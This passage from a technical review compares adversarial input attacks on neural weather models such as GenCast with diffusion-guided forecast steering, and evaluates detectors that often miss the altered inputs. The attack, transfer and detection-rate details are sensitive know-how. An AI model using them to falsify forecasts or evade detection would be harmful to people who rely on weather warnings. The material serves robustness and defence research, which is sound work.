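The attack studies haven't used a referee, but a tester could adapt the idea by keeping only the steps that bring both models closer to the false forecast. If the attack then achieves almost nothing, its original success probably depended on one network. If it still works, the perturbation is worth trying in a physics-based model.

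### Steering the forecast instead of attacking the input

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* tries to separate artefacts from plausible changes by producing the perturbation in another way. After each of GenCast's 20 rounds of denoising except the last, the program shifts the partly refined forecast slightly in the direction that reduces later rain:

new estimate = estimate − λ · (gradient of the average rainfall in the target area)

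The perturbation is the difference between the steered 12-hour forecast and the ordinary one. The program adds the perturbation's temperature and wind changes to the ordinary forecast and runs GenCast for another 12 hours. GenCast keeps refining the forecast after each shift, so it can remove changes that don't fit the weather patterns it has learned. The comparison attack uses the method of Imgrund and colleagues to change the same fields directly.

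The table shows averages over the 219 rain events. The last two columns compare each 12-hour rainfall forecast with the ordinary forecast outside the target area, assuming the published errors are in metres.

| Method | Rain removed from target | Average absolute change elsewhere | RMS change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 95% | 0.435 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Steering, λ = 1,000 | 31% | 0.003 mm | 0.09 mm |
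| Steering, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 0.008 mm | 0.26 mm |
| Steering, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 0.010 mm | 0.34 mm |

Outside the target area, the attack's RMS change was about five times that of the strongest steering, but its average absolute change was about 40 times as large, so the attack evidently altered rainfall slightly over much of the globe. In the Indian and Mozambican examples, however, the rain at the target vanished without any increase in neighbouring areas, which the study considers unrealistic.

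This comparison favours steering, because the attack made larger changes to the input and removed more rain. A fairer test would lower the attack's budget until the attack removed 85% of the rain, as steering did, and then compare the side effects.

The study also checks in three ways whether the perturbations are plausible, one of which is to look at their height in the atmosphere. Steering concentrated its changes in the lower and middle levels, where most heavy rain forms, while the attack's largest changes were higher up. The attack's pattern resembles SFNO's unexplained sensitivity at upper levels, but it may also come from the optimiser, because a search that rescales its steps for each level can make large changes even where they have little effect.

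Another check compares GenCast's internal values over the 20 rounds with those produced by real ERA5 states. Under attack, the values moved sharply away from the ERA5 values after about round 14, both inside and outside the target area. With steering they stayed closer, and outside the target they matched those of the ordinary forecast. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because GenCast itself shaped the steered perturbation, so the good fit is partly a result of the method. The real weather also included the heavy rain, so a method that removes less rain will tend to stay closer to the ERA5 values.

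The remaining check is to add the perturbations to GraphCast's input. In the published examples, both methods reduced the rain GraphCast forecast for India and Brazil. In Japan, where a typhoon caused the rain, the attack largely failed and steering only partly worked. This check is the most informative of the three because the optimisation did not use GraphCast, although GraphCast is closely related to GenCast.

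The study says that testing the perturbation in a physics-based model would be more rigorous, but it doesn't do so. Such models need balanced starting states, and an unbalanced perturbation may fade within hours. If the perturbation failed to transfer, it would be hard to tell whether it was an artefact of GenCast or merely out of balance. A successful transfer would be easier to interpret. The perturbation that moved Typhoon Chanthu in FuXi had a similar effect in WRF, which is the best sign so far that an optimised perturbation can exploit a sensitivity that isn't confined to neural networks.

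### Detecting altered inputs

Even if a defender knew the normal variance of the errors exactly, the chi-square test would detect only about 3% of the smallest successful GenCast attacks on wind and temperature, and 0.2% of those on rainfall. The test measures the amount of noise but not its pattern. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that checks for physical inconsistencies might do better.

Deng and colleagues tested a detector that does use patterns. It learns the main patterns of variation in unaltered starting states, rebuilds each new state from them, and measures how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. With a threshold that 95% of unaltered states pass, it flagged three of ten Cyc-Attack inputs. They then used examples of the attack to give more weight to the variables it disturbs most. Trained on nine storms at a time and tested on the tenth, this version flagged eight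 of ten. With a threshold that 98% of unaltered states pass, the first version flagged one and the weighted version flagged seven. At 99%, neither flagged any.

With only ten storms, the 95% intervals for the detection rate are wide, from about 11% to 60% for the original detector and from 49% to 94% for the improved one. The improved detector was also tested only on the kind of attack it was trained on, so its performance on other attacks is unknown. Neither version flagged any of the ten unaltered inputs, but the 95% threshold is designed to flag one unaltered input in 20. A system that starts a forecast every six hours would therefore have a false alarm about every five days.
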